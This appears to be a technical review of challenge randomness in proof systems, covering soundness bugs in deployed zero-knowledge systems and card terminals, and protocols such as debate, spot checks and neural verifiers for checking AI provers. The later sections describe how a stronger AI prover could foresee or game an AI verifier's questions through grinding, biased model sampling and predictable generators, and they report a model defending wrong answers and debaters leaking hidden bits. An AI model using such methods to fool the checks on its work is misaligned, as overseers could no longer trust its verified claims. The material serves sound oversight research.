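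In June, a researcher at the company zkSecurity reported another flaw, this one involving transfer fees, which are also hidden. The sender proves that the fee is either the correct percentage or the maximum allowed, without revealing which. In such an either-or proof, the prover chooses the challenge for one half itself, so it can fake that half. The two halves' challenges must add up to the verifier's challenge, which fixes the second one and forces the prover to answer it honestly.

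Solana's program then computed one more random number, w, to merge several equations into one. With two equations whose errors are e₁ and e₂, the merged check is

e₁ + w·e₂ = 0.

If the errors are fixed before w, they almost never cancel. But w did not depend on the challenge that the prover picked, so the prover could compute w first and then pick a challenge that made the errors cancel. Adding one line of code fixed the bug. zkSecurity's *Uncovering the Phantom Challenge Soundness Bug in Solana's ZK ElGamal Proof Program* explains that it was easy to miss because challenges normally come from the verifier, and programmers don't expect to have to hash them.

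By then Solana had switched off confidential transfers, and on 19 June it disabled the whole proof-checking program. The Solana Foundation's *Post Mortem* (2025) on this flaw reports no known exploit and almost no real use of the feature. zkSecurity considers any attack detectable because the recipient and a designated authority can both decrypt the transfer amount and the fee, so the lack of a known exploit is some evidence that none occurred. A competitive audit that August and September, Code4rena's *Solana Foundation* (2025), found no flaws of high or medium severity.

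The six systems in OtterSec's report are general-purpose, so a forger could "prove" almost any false result of a computation. OtterSec invited readers to produce an accepted proof of a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. In each system, the challenges should have depended on all the values that the verifier later used, but the hash left some out:

| System | Left out of the hash | Repaired |
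|---|---|---|
| Jolt | Claimed totals for its sumchecks | October 2025 |
| Nexus | Each component's claimed total | October 2025 |
| Cairo-M | Program inputs, outputs and final state | October 2025 |
| Binius64 | Public inputs and outputs | December 2025 |
| Expander | Public inputs | January 2026 |
| Ceno | Claimed results for memory and table lookups | March 2026 |

In most of them, forging a proof took only a small set of linear equations. Ceno required a quadratic.

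Two OtterSec researchers later found a related flaw in Jellyfish, a Plonk implementation from Espresso Systems. Sheoran and Wik (2026), in *Unverified evaluations in Dusk's PLONK*, report that Jellyfish hashed only six of 15 values before computing the challenge that combined them. They did not know of anyone using the affected mode in production.

Their main finding was a new flaw in Dusk, by then a live network whose currency was worth about $60 million. The hash was complete this time, but the verifier accepted four values from the prover without checking them against the commitments it already held. The prover could therefore wait for the challenge and then set one of those values to balance the final equation. Hashing a value late does not prevent this if nothing ties the value to what the prover committed to earlier. On a local test network, Sheoran and Wik forged 2,000 DUSK and sent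 1,337 of it to an honest user's wallet. Dusk repaired the flaw a day after they reported it, in February 2026.

A proof can also be sound but establish too little. Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, tested a generic proof that a reward model, which scores a language model's answers, had computed a certain score. The proof remained valid after six kinds of substitution in the surrounding information, such as the request and the model version. This was a laboratory comparison on two small models, and the substitutions did not require predicting a challenge.

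### Why the error keeps coming back

Academic papers usually describe the interactive protocol, in which the order of messages already commits the prover, and leave the hashing to programmers. Some papers that did spell out the hashing got it wrong, including Bulletproofs and Plonk, which corrected its description within a few months of publication. OtterSec adds that proof systems have layers, and the people who write one layer may assume that another handles the hash. Hashing also takes time, which tempts programmers to leave out values that seem safe to omit.

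Ordinary testing rarely catches a missing input to the hash that generates the challenges. Tests run an honest prover, whose proofs pass even when an input is missing, and random changes to a proof almost never produce a forgery. Libraries help only in part. According to zkSecurity's audit, Solana's code used a library called Merlin, but Dao and colleagues point out that Merlin does not detect missing inputs. They designed Decree, a tool that has programmers list the inputs in advance and reports an error if one is missing.

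None of the researchers who reported these hashing flaws found an attacker using one. For systems that hide payments, this is weak evidence that no attack occurred, because a successful forgery may leave no trace. Rekt's *Default Settings* describes two attacks as the first confirmed live exploits of deployed zero-knowledge cryptography, and attributes them to mathematics that "was never finished" rather than broken. The cases are also a poor guide to how common the problem is, because they come from people who went looking for flaws and published what they found. Only the survey measures flaws against a known total, and it covers open-source code up to 2023.

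### Predictable numbers in payment terminals

When the challenge does not come from a hash, the verifier has to generate unpredictable numbers itself. Bank card payments are a well-documented case in which the verifier failed to do so.

When someone pays with a chip card, the terminal sends the card a 32-bit "unpredictable number". The card uses a secret key it shares with the issuing bank to compute a code from this number, the amount, the date and other details. The bank checks the code. A correct code is supposed to show that the real card is in the terminal now, because nobody could have known the number earlier.

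Mike Bond and colleagues found in *Chip and Skim* (2014) that some terminals and cash machines used a counter, a clock or a home-made algorithm to generate the challenge number they send to a payment card. A criminal who can predict the number and gets brief access to a card, for instance through a tampered shop terminal, can record the card's answers to future numbers and play one back later from a fake card. The criminal never learns the secret key, but to the bank it looks as if the real card was there.

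The investigation started with cash withdrawals in Majorca that a bank had refused to refund. In the cash machine's log, 17 of the number's 32 bits never changed, and the other 15 behaved like a counter that restarted about every three minutes. That leaves at most 32,768 possible numbers instead of 4.3 billion. A thief who had 100 recorded answers but didn't know the counter's position would succeed about once in 330 attempts, and one who could time the transaction would succeed much more often. A counter could also pass the official certification test, which only required the numbers in four consecutive transactions to differ.

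Bond and colleagues found weak random number generators in widely used cash machines from the largest manufacturers and built working demonstrations of the attack. They argued that the attack could explain some of the frauds in which banks had blamed the customer on the grounds that chip cards cannot be cloned. This is better evidence of real exploitation than exists for any of the hashing flaws, but it is indirect, because the bank's records look the same whether a thief used a recorded answer or the real card.

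Replacing the counter with a good random number generator does not fully solve the problem. The bank relies on the terminal's number but cannot tell when the terminal drew it. Malicious software in the terminal, or a device on the line to the bank, can replace the fresh number with one for which the thief already has an answer. Bond and colleagues reported a likely real-world case of this. More than a year after they warned the banks about both problems, the banks had acted only on the poor random numbers.

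## Proof protocols for AI provers

A bank can check a payment card's code by recomputing it, but an AI system's work is often harder to check because whether it is correct may depend on human judgement or on an outside source such as the web. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, give the example of a language model that writes a long legal contract. Every passage has to be right in a human expert's judgement, but paying an expert to read the whole contract would be too expensive. Several groups have designed protocols in which the AI system is the prover and the verifier needs only a few human judgements or a series of small checks.

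### Questions that no judge can answer

The standard interactive proofs, such as sumcheck and GKR, do not work for such claims because they draw their challenges from a finite field. Suppose the contract has two passages, and a lawyer labels each one 1 for sound or 0 for unsound, giving verdicts y₀ and y₁. At the end of the protocol, the verifier would need the value of their multilinear extension, (1 − X)y₀ + X·y₁, at a random point such as X = 53. The lawyer can judge passages 0 and 1, but there is no passage 53. The verifier could compute the value as −52y₀ + 53y₁, but only with both verdicts. For a contract with 1,000 passages, it would almost always need all 1,000 verdicts, which is the work the protocol was meant to avoid.

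Complexity theorists model the lawyer or the database as an oracle, which answers questions but whose inner workings neither party can use. A theorem relativises if it stays true no matter which oracle the prover and verifier can both consult. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because with a random oracle there are almost certainly problems that a computer can solve in polynomial memory but that have no interactive proof with a single prover.

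The alignment team of the UK AI Security Institute holds that a result about interactive proofs must relativise to matter for AI safety. This rule of thumb applies to tasks that depend on human judgement. Ordinary protocols still apply where an exact checker exists, as for a matrix product.

### Debate

Adding a second prover is one way to make the theorem relativise. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a weak judge. Any PSPACE problem can be written as a game in which two players take turns choosing values and a quick check of the final position decides the winner. The judge only has to check that position, so it can query the oracle on ordinary inputs and never needs the oracle's value at a point in a finite field.

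In this idealised debate the judge tosses no coins, so the debaters have no randomness to predict. A debater with a winning strategy wins even if its opponent knows everything about the judge. The opposing debater, rather than randomness, protects the judge. This requires that both models have an incentive to debate, that they are equally able, and that one of them is truthful. Chen and colleagues doubt that these assumptions are realistic.

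The debaters in the 2018 theorem may also need unlimited computing power. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras published a "doubly efficient" debate in 2024, in which polynomial time is enough for both debaters. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the version for an oracle whose answers vary, as people's do. Debater A claims that a long computation, which consults the oracle along the way, accepts with probability at least 2/3. Debater B disputes this. They go through the computation one bit at a time:

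1. A estimates the probability that the next bit is 1.
2. Each debater obtains a random number between 0 and 1 from a separate copy of its opponent. They add the two numbers and drop the whole part.
3. The bit is 1 if the result is at most A's estimate, and 0 otherwise.
4. B may stop the debate and dispute the estimate. The verifier then samples that one step many times and decides who was right.

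For example, if the estimate is 0.6 and the numbers are 0.3 and 0.9, their sum modulo 1 is 0.2, which is below 0.6, so the bit is 1. The sum modulo 1 is uniformly random as long as at least one of the numbers is uniform and independent of the other. If B never objects, the last bit decides the debate.

These coins come from the debaters rather than the verifier, and A sees them only after it has given its estimate. If A knew all the coins in advance, it could win with a false claim while giving only accurate estimates, so B would have nothing to dispute. A claim is false if the computation accepts with probability below 1/3, but that probability may still be 30 percent. A could try such claims until it found one for which the coins made the computation accept, which would take three or four attempts on average.

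Foreknowledge also helps A when the claim is already fixed. Whenever a number falls very close to the true probability, A can choose the bit by slightly adjusting its estimate, and it can work out which bit leads to acceptance.

The verifier examines only the step that B disputes and does no random audits, so A gains nothing by guessing which step will be audited. But an error that B misses or ignores goes unchecked. A dishonest debater may even construct an obfuscated argument, one whose flaw is very hard to find.

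The audit requires many samples of the disputed step. The number depends on a constant K, which limits how much small errors in single steps can shift the final probability. With d = 150K, the verifier takes 192d² × ln 100 samples, or about 20 million for K = 1. As the theory requires, this number does not grow with the length of the computation, but no group of human judges could supply that many answers.

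Holland and colleagues study a different weakness, in which a debater leaks information to the verifier without causing a false verdict. In their example, a debater truthfully argues that a bridge is unsafe while selecting evidence that hints at neglected maintenance. In the formal model, A adds a small amount Δ to every estimate if a hidden bit is +1 and subtracts it if the bit is −1. As long as Δ is below 1/(16d), or 1/2,400 for K = 1, A's chance of winning hardly changes. But the information leaked to the verifier grows at least in proportion to Δ² times the number of steps, until a sizeable share of the secret has leaked.

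The remedy lets B also dispute the average error over the last W rounds. A then loses almost every time if it has a steady bias of 1/(d√W) or more, while an unbiased A with a true claim still wins at least 60 percent of the time. The verifier has to sample every step in the disputed window, which takes about 600 billion oracle answers for W = 10,000 and K = 1.

B again decides where the audit falls, and everyone knows what the audit measures. A debater can therefore evade it by alternating the sign of the bias, starting with plus for one value of the hidden bit and minus for the other. The errors cancel over any even number of rounds, but the pattern still reveals the bit. Holland and colleagues claim only that their check limits the strategy they analysed.

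### One prover and random spot checks

Chen and colleagues asked whether a single prover is enough. In general it is not, and they cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no relativising interactive proof covers every computation. For example, suppose the claim is that an even number of a million passages are unsound. One false answer about a passage reverses the result, and a verifier that checks 200 answers at random has a 1-in-5,000 chance of finding it. To be reasonably sure of finding it, the verifier would have to check a large share of the answers.

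They therefore restrict the computation or the oracle. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same when someone changes at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers. For example, if 70 percent of the answers are "yes" and a majority decides, changing 1 percent of them does not change the output. The definition must hold for every input, so it excludes a plain majority vote that might be close.

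For robust computations, their simplest protocol is an argument:

1. The prover runs the computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer. It commits to the list with a hash tree, which lets it reveal single entries later.
2. It proves that the computation accepts if the answers on the list are right. This step takes the answers as given, so it can use a standard succinct argument, with no need for the oracle.
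3. The verifier draws 2/ε positions at random, and the prover reveals those entries.
4. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and accepts if every answer matches.

With a million questions and ε = 1 percent, the verifier needs only 200 human judgements. If more than 1 percent of the listed answers are wrong, all 200 draws miss them with probability at most 0.99^200, or about 13 percent. If 1 percent or fewer are wrong, robustness guarantees that the result is still right. The theorem bounds the error of a single run at 1/2, which also covers the small chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. Repeating the protocol lowers the error.

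The 200 positions are the most important coins here. The prover sees them after it has committed to the list, when they can be public. If it knew them earlier, it could answer those 200 questions correctly and choose the other 999,800 answers freely, which would normally be enough to produce any result.

Predicting the human judge, however, does not undermine soundness, because the prover in this model can consult the same oracle as the verifier. The soundness proof therefore already allows for a prover that knows the judge's answer to every question. Only the verifier's choice of questions has to be unpredictable.

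The other protocols for robust computations are proofs rather than arguments. They use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few entries of a long list and has to reject only if the list is far from every acceptable one. Here the list consists of the true questions and answers. At the end of the conversation, the verifier names the entries it wants, the prover supplies them, and the verifier asks the oracle those questions.

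The prover might still supply a question that the computation never produced. If all the questions depend only on the input, the verifier can rule this out with GKR, because the part of the computation that produces them does not involve the oracle. The finite-field challenges then concern ordinary arithmetic, and the human judge receives only ordinary questions.

### Checksums that fix the answers first

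The problem is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers, for example when a lawyer looks for conflicts only between clauses already judged ambiguous. The proof of proximity shows that the later questions follow from some list close to the true list of earlier answers. Many lists are that close, and the prover could choose among them after seeing which entries the verifier requested.

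To prevent this, the prover begins by sending a checksum of each level of questions and answers. Suppose there are four answers, and the prover can change at most one without being caught. Let the checksum be the sum of the answers together with the sum of each answer times its position, both modulo 97. The true answers 1, 0, 1, 1 have the checksum (3, 8). To pretend that the third answer is 0, the prover has to send (2, 5). It cannot later claim instead that the first answer is 0, because that list has the checksum (2, 7). No two lists that each differ from the truth in at most one place have the same checksum.

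The general version uses Reed–Solomon codes, a family of error-correcting codes. To cover up to ρ changes, the checksum needs 2ρ numbers. Two different lists within ρ changes of the truth can't have the same checksum, because their difference would then be a nonzero codeword with at most 2ρ nonzero entries, and every nonzero codeword in this code has at least 2ρ + 1. The checksum is a weaker commitment than a hash, because lists far from the truth can share it. But it relies on no cryptographic assumption, so the protocol remains a proof.

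After the checksums, the verifier works backwards from the last level of questions to the first, using one proof of proximity per level. Each proof also confirms that the lists match their checksums. A final run of GKR confirms the questions at the first level. The verifier reveals its public coins round by round, and a prover that knew them early could fit its messages to them, as in sumcheck.

The bounds in the table omit constants, logarithmic factors, and factors that depend on the length of a question or the cryptographic security level. The input has length n, and the computation has depth D and asks ℓ questions in d levels. The proofs have error 2^(−σ).

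| Setting | Sound against | Oracle queries | Rounds | Verifier's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust, one level | Every prover | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, d levels | Every prover | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| Robust, any levels | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | Logarithmic | n |

The proofs reduce the need for human judgement more than they reduce computation. With a million questions, ε = 1 percent and a depth of 100, the term εℓD is also a million. The argument system avoids this term, but a prover that can break the hash function can fool the verifier.

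The last row concerns an oracle that is a low-degree polynomial over a finite field. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its queries to the oracle and another that encodes the answers. The verifier then draws a random point u, learns the value of both polynomials at u, and queries the oracle once. As in sumcheck, a wrong polynomial almost never passes at a random point, but a prover that knew u beforehand would only need its polynomial to be correct at u.

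A human judge cannot answer a question about a random field element, so this version suits databases. Any table of bits has a low-degree extension, but the extension's value at a random point generally depends on every entry in the table, so someone the verifier trusts would have to process the whole database to supply it.

How useful the robust protocols are depends on how many tasks are robust. Chen and colleagues suggest making a task robust through redundancy, such as by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But repeating each question is not enough, because the tolerance for errors has to come from the task as a whole. Suppose a result depends on each of 1,000 judgements, and 100 people answer each question. Changing about 50 of the 100,000 answers can flip one majority and change the result, so ε is at most about 1/2,000. The verifier would need around 4,000 judgements,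 compared with 1,000 if it asked one person every question.

Chen and colleagues leave open the search for a general method, and they have not tested the protocols on real tasks. All four protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation, and it may not have one when the AI system does something that people do not know how to do.

### A person who draws requirements at random

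In these protocols the verifier is a program that sometimes consults people. Zhang and colleagues make a person the verifier, as in their example of an organizer who checks a conference schedule. The claim has to break down into J requirements, such that a false claim violates at least one. In each round the person draws one requirement uniformly at random, asks the language model for the relevant records, and checks them against the originals. A false claim therefore passes a round with probability at most

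1 − 1/J,

whatever the model replies.

A running score starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by the inverse of this bound. For an error target of 5 percent, the person accepts the claim once the score reaches 20 and rejects it if any check fails. If the claim is false, the expected score never rises from one round to the next. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is therefore at most 1/20, even if the model adapts its answers as it goes.

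With J = 50, each pass multiplies the score by 1/0.98. The number of passes needed is

ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 = 148.3,

rounded up to 149. That is almost three times the number of requirements. Checking all 50 once would settle the matter, provided the person made no mistakes. Random draws save work only if a false claim is sure to violate many requirements. If it had to violate at least five of the 50, for example, 29 passes would be enough. A dishonest prover has every reason to violate only one.

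Human error makes this harder. If the person gets 90 percent of the checks right, the number of rounds rises to 165, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls to 0.9^165, or about 3 in 100 million. To accept true claims at least 80 percent of the time over 149 rounds, the person would need to get about 99.85 percent of checks right.

The draws need to stay secret only until the schedule, the records and the list of requirements are fixed. After that, if the person draws the one requirement that the schedule violates, no answer from the model can make the check pass. But if the model knows all 149 draws before it writes the schedule, it can violate a requirement that is never drawn and pass every round. Because the person draws with replacement, about 2.5 of the 50 requirements are never drawn on average. The chance that at least one is never drawn is about 94 percent, so knowing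 the draws in advance raises the model's chance of success from 5 percent to 94 percent.

The draws also have to be uniform. If the person picks requirements by feel and the model can tell that one of them comes up only once in 500 rounds, it can violate that one. The bound on its chance of passing a round then weakens to 1 − 1/500, and meeting a 5 percent target takes 1,497 rounds.

A reviewer will usually also want to follow up on suspicious answers. Zhang and colleagues allow this by having the reviewer ask a random question with probability λ, set before each round, and otherwise choose one based on the dialogue. The bound becomes 1 − λ/J, because the proof assumes that the chosen questions never reveal an error. Every pass counts the same, whether the question was random or chosen. If half the questions are random and J is 50, a reviewer who makes no mistakes needs 299 passes. In Zhang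 and colleagues' example, with 100 requirements, one random question in five and 90 percent of checks done correctly, the reviewer needs 1,663.

Zhang and colleagues ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, with no score and no random draws from a list. They did not test the protocol with people. In two of the simulations, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 had to defend a wrong answer to each of 198 difficult science questions against the smaller Haiku 4.5. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers in one simulation and 18 in the other, where Sonnet was also told that its questioner was a smaller model. That difference could easily be chance.

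On a harder set of questions, where Sonnet gave its own answers, Haiku accepted 32 percent of the initially wrong answers unchanged but only 25 percent of the right ones, so free questioning gave no protection on this set. These results come from particular pairs of models and don't show how much a better deceiver could achieve.

### Verifiers that learn what to ask

For many tasks, nobody can write a complete list of requirements. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) instead train a neural network as the verifier. It learns from examples with known answers what to ask a more capable network, the prover, and when to accept its claims. Training rewards the verifier for correct verdicts and the prover for getting its claims accepted, whether or not they are true.

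Valid proof systems provably correspond to the equilibria of a game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first and the prover then chooses the best reply. As usual, the prover may know the verifier's whole program, including its weights. The verifier's strategy assigns a probability to each possible message, and random numbers, called coins, select the message it sends. The prover sees each message only when it arrives. If it could predict all of them, the conversation could prove no more than a written proof.

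In one experiment, the verifier had to decide whether two small graphs were isomorphic. With one prover and several rounds, it learned to classify the pairs almost perfectly. A simple strategy that works for this task is to pick a random vertex in one graph and ask the prover for the matching vertex in the other. A prover that knew the vertex before the graphs were fixed would need a convincing match only for that vertex.

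The second experiment was closer to real use. The verifier, GPT-4o-mini, had to decide whether a Python program met its specification, with help from the stronger GPT-4o. Half the programs contained a subtle bug, typically a change of about seven characters. After eight rounds of training, the best protocols were around 11 percent more accurate than a verifier trained alone. Some of that advantage may have come from the training method, because a modified method also made the verifier trained alone much more accurate.

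A verifier trained this way has no guarantee that holds against all provers. The theorem applies only if training reaches an equilibrium for the worst case over every possible input, but the experiments used simpler training on a limited set of examples. To estimate worst-case performance, Hammond and Adam-Day ran the trained pair ten times on each test program and counted the programs on which the verifier was wrong every time. This tests the verifier only against the prover it trained with, and a new prover could look for weaknesses that the old one never found. Hammond and Adam-Day warn against treating the method as a guarantee of safety and add that it involves training a powerful model to mislead a weaker one.

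They contrast their approach with self-proving models, developed by Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum. In self-proving models, the designers write the verifier by hand and train only the prover. Soundness then holds against every prover, and training affects only how often the model proves its correct answers. This works only for tasks that already have an interactive proof.

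## Whether a more capable AI holding the verifier's weights can anticipate it

Suppose the verifier is a language model and the prover is a stronger model with a complete copy of it, including its instructions and its weights (the billions of numbers that training produced). How much the prover can foresee depends on where the verifier's randomness comes from. The prover can foresee every question if the verifier uses no randomness, but only how likely each question is if the verifier uses fresh randomness from outside the model.

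### From weights to text

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It reads the prompt and everything written so far, and computes a score z_i for every token in its vocabulary. A sampler turns the scores into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T),

where T is a setting called the temperature. The sampler then draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick a token. If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it picks the first when u is below 0.5, the second when u is between 0.5 and 0.8, and the third otherwise. The model adds the chosen token to the text and starts again. At temperature zero, the sampler always takes the token with the highest score and needs no random number.

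Everything here except u is determined by the weights, the prompt and the settings. The prompt includes the prover's latest message, which the prover already knows. The random numbers usually come from a pseudorandom generator started from a short seed.

### No sampling, or a known seed

If the verifier runs at temperature zero, or the prover knows the seed, the prover can run its copy of the verifier and read the next question before committing to anything. It can also keep revising its draft and rerunning the copy until the copy produces a convenient question. This is the grinding attack on the Fiat–Shamir transform, with the language model in place of the hash function.

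For example, suppose a contract has 100 passages, 20 of them unsound, and the verifier checks 10. A random choice of 10 misses all the unsound passages about 9.5 percent of the time. If every change of wording in effect produces a new random choice, the prover needs about ten or eleven drafts on average to find one that passes.

This attack requires the copy to produce exactly the same text as the original, and engineers have often treated the output of graphics processors (GPUs) as slightly noisy. The noise comes from rounding. A computer that keeps three significant digits computes (1,000 + 4) + 4 as 1,000, because each 4 disappears in rounding, but it computes 1,000 + (4 + 4) as 1,010. GPUs add thousands of numbers in parallel, and the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. If two tokens have almost equal scores, a difference in the last digits can change which one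 the sampler picks, and the rest of the text may then differ.

*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that the order of the additions is nearly always fixed. Repeated runs of the same model on the same input gave identical results down to the last bit, using standard software with no special settings. The only real source of noise was a type of instruction that lets parallel threads add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. It appeared only in certain routines for unpacking weights stored as integers.

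To reproduce an output, one has to know five things about how the model ran:

1. the type of GPU;
2. the exact weights, in the number format that the system uses;
3. how the system divides the computation among several GPUs;
4. the software versions and any custom routines;
5. the batch size at every step, which is the number of requests that the GPU processes together.

The list does not cover the sampler's settings and random numbers, which the prover also needs.

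The prover does not need the same type of GPU as the verifier. Cankaya wrote a program that imitates the rounding of several NVIDIA GPUs on an ordinary processor. For the most complicated part of the small model Qwen3-4B, it matched all 71 million intermediate values compared. The program does not yet cover the "mixture of experts" design of most leading models, though most such models also gave identical results when Cankaya reran them on the same hardware.

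Cankaya wanted to let an outside inspector rerun an AI company's computations to check its claims about them. A dishonest prover could use the same five facts to rerun its verifier. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. The other four are fixed features of the system, and an intruder who copies the weights might well copy those too.

An unknown batch size is a poor substitute for random coins. It can change the verifier's question only when tokens are nearly tied, and a prover that can send requests to the same server may be able to influence it. Cankaya also found that the content of the other requests never mattered. Batch size made no difference when the model was reading a prompt of more than about 4,000 tokens.

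### Questions the model picks "at random"

A developer might instead run the verifier at a normal temperature and tell it to pick a passage at random. The sampler's numbers may be perfectly unpredictable, but the weights determine how likely each passage is to be picked.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) showed in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that a language model's random choices can be spread very unevenly. They asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for a random choice in several formats, with 200 separate calls for each format at temperature 1. The table adds the min-entropy, computed from the share of the most common answer. For the numbers from 1 to 100, this is −log₂(0.775), or about 0.37 bits.

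| Request | Most common answer | Share of calls | Min-entropy | Min-entropy of a fair choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number from 1 to 10 | 7 | 97% | 0.04 bits | 3.32 bits |
| Coin flip | heads | 85% | 0.23 bits | 1 bit |
| Number from 1 to 100 | 42 | 78% | 0.37 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Letter of the alphabet | G | 47% | 1.10 bits | 4.70 bits |

Suppose a prover can prepare a convincing answer to only one of 100 possible questions. If the verifier chooses uniformly at random, the prover succeeds 1 percent of the time. If GPT-4o picks the question number, the prover prepares for question 42 and succeeds 77.5 percent of the time. The min-entropy bound allows exactly this increase, since GPT-4o's choice has about 6.3 bits less min-entropy than a uniform one, and 2^6.3 is about 78.

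A prover can also hide a flaw where the verifier rarely looks. Only 15 of the 100 numbers came up in the 200 calls. All 200 checks would have missed a flaw in any of the other 85 passages, while 200 fair draws would have had about an 87 percent chance of finding it.

GPT-4o was still predictable when told not to pick 42, choosing 37 in 52 percent of calls. Jang and colleagues also tested five other models on the numbers from 1 to 100. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose 47 all 200 times. GPT-5.4 did best, choosing 59 different numbers, the most common of which, 73, came up in 11 percent of calls. Its min-entropy was only about 3.2 bits, less than half that of a uniform random choice.

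Most of the bias seems to come from the training that teaches a model to follow instructions. In all three model families that Jang and colleagues could compare, the model was closer to the requested probabilities before this training than after it. Raising the temperature doesn't help much. When GPT-4o was asked to choose between two options with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, its scores for them were so far apart that the sampler would have needed a temperature of about 17 to match those probabilities, and the maximum setting is 2.

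A prover with the weights can compute the probabilities of the verifier's choices directly, while one without them can estimate these probabilities by observing the choices. In *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, Gu, De and colleagues (2026) told Google's Gemini models to guard four servers by inspecting one per request, each with equal probability. If the models had done so, an attacker targeting one server per request would have got through 75 percent of the time. Over 1,024 calls per model, an attacker who always chose the least inspected server would have got through 96.6 percent of the time against Gemini 3 Flash, and 99.9 percent against Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

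Broader tests also find large biases, though their size varies between models:

- Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026), in *UnpredictaBench*, set 448 sampling tasks and drew 100 answers for each. They counted a task as passed if a statistical test did not reject the answers as a sample from the right distribution. GPT-5.4 passed about 15 percent of the tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.6 about 5 percent, while the much smaller Qwen3.5-2B passed about 18 percent. No model passed more than 40 percent. Letting models reason first helped somewhat.
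- Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, gave seven models 200 choices between equivalent options, with 50 draws for each. They used an entropy score that is 1 for a fair choice and 0 when the answer never changes. On text tasks in English, the scores ranged from 0.11 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.78 for Kimi K2.5.

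These studies show that a more capable verifier is not necessarily less predictable, but they do not cover the newest models of late 2026.

### Better ways of asking

The number of options makes some difference. GPT-4o picked its most frequent number in 97 percent of draws from ten numbers and 78 percent of draws from 100. The method of asking matters much more. When Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o write down the probabilities and used ordinary software to draw from them, the average distance from the requested distribution fell from 0.52 to 0.03, on a scale where 0 is a perfect match.

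Asking for a list of 20 draws in a single call worked equally well by this measure, but the lists came out in almost the same order every time. A verifier that used such a list to choose its questions would cover all the options in the right proportions, but the prover would know nearly the whole sequence in advance. A test that only counts how often each answer appears cannot detect this.

Gu and colleagues found a similar problem when they showed Gemini 2.5 Pro all its previous choices. Its picks from 0 to 9 became roughly uniform, but it tended to avoid numbers close to its latest ones. A prover that had seen the earlier questions could therefore guess the next one better than chance.

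In *Mutual Debiasing via Dual-Seed Comparison for Probabilistic Sampling in Large Language Models*, Guo, Lv and colleagues (2026) tried to get better randomness from language models without outside tools. They first asked six models for random 16-character strings. All the strings were biased, and Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available characters. In their method, the model writes two such strings, shuffles each one, and compares them position by position. At each position, the model writes a 1 if the first string's character comes later in the standard character order, and a 0 otherwise.

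If the two characters are independent draws from the same biased distribution, each is equally likely to come later. The only bias towards 0 comes from ties. If 6 percent of positions are ties, for example, a 1 comes up 47 percent of the time. Sixteen comparisons give one of 65,536 numbers, which the model converts into the draw it needs. Guo and colleagues tested five models on five distributions, and in 24 of the 25 combinations this method came closer to the target than both direct requests and a method that uses one string.

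The method improves the frequencies, but its randomness still comes from the sampler. If the prover knows the sampler's seed, it can reproduce both strings and everything that follows from them.

### Weak random number generators

The simpler solution is to let software pick the question. The verifier's safety then depends on the software's random number generator. *One RNG to Rule Them All* (2026) lists the Mersenne Twister, Philox and ThreeFry among the most common generators. These are fast and their output passes statistical tests, but someone trying to predict that output may still be able to.

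One of the oldest designs is the linear congruential generator, which computes each number from the last one:

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + c mod m.

With a = 5, c = 3 and m = 16, starting from 7, the generator produces 7, 6, 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0, 3, 2, 13, 4 and then repeats. The numbers follow simple patterns even though they look disordered. Odd and even numbers alternate, the remainders after division by 4 repeat in the order 3, 2, 1, 0, and any two numbers eight places apart differ by 8. Anyone who has noticed the last pattern can predict the other eight numbers from the first eight.

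Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025) showed in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* that small networks of the kind used in language models discover such patterns by themselves. For a known modulus m of 2^32, a two-layer network learned to predict the next number with 100 percent accuracy for values of a and c it had never seen. Training took about 22 hours on four GPUs. The networks looked back 2, 4, 8 or more places and copied the digits that repeat, as in the small example. The sequence length they needed grew roughly as the fourth root of m. When the modulus was also new to the network, prediction worked for moduli up to 2^16.

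NumPy, a widely used software library, uses a harder design by default, called a permuted congruential generator. It runs a linear congruential generator in secret, then scrambles each number and outputs only part of it. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained networks with up to about 50 million parameters on small versions:

- For a hidden state of 16 bits, networks trained on one variant were nearly always right after seeing 128 outputs.
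- A single network trained on several variants at once was right more than 90 percent of the time after 512 outputs.
- When a simpler generator with the same state size revealed only one bit of each number, a network guessed that bit correctly 95 percent of the time by the 256th output.

The largest modulus tested was 2^22, and from 2^20 upwards the networks learned only if training started with smaller generators. For a modulus m, a network needed about ½√m outputs to reach 90 percent accuracy, which is 1,024 for m = 2^22. If the same rule held for NumPy's generator, which has a 128-bit state, a network would need about 2^63 outputs, or nine billion billion.

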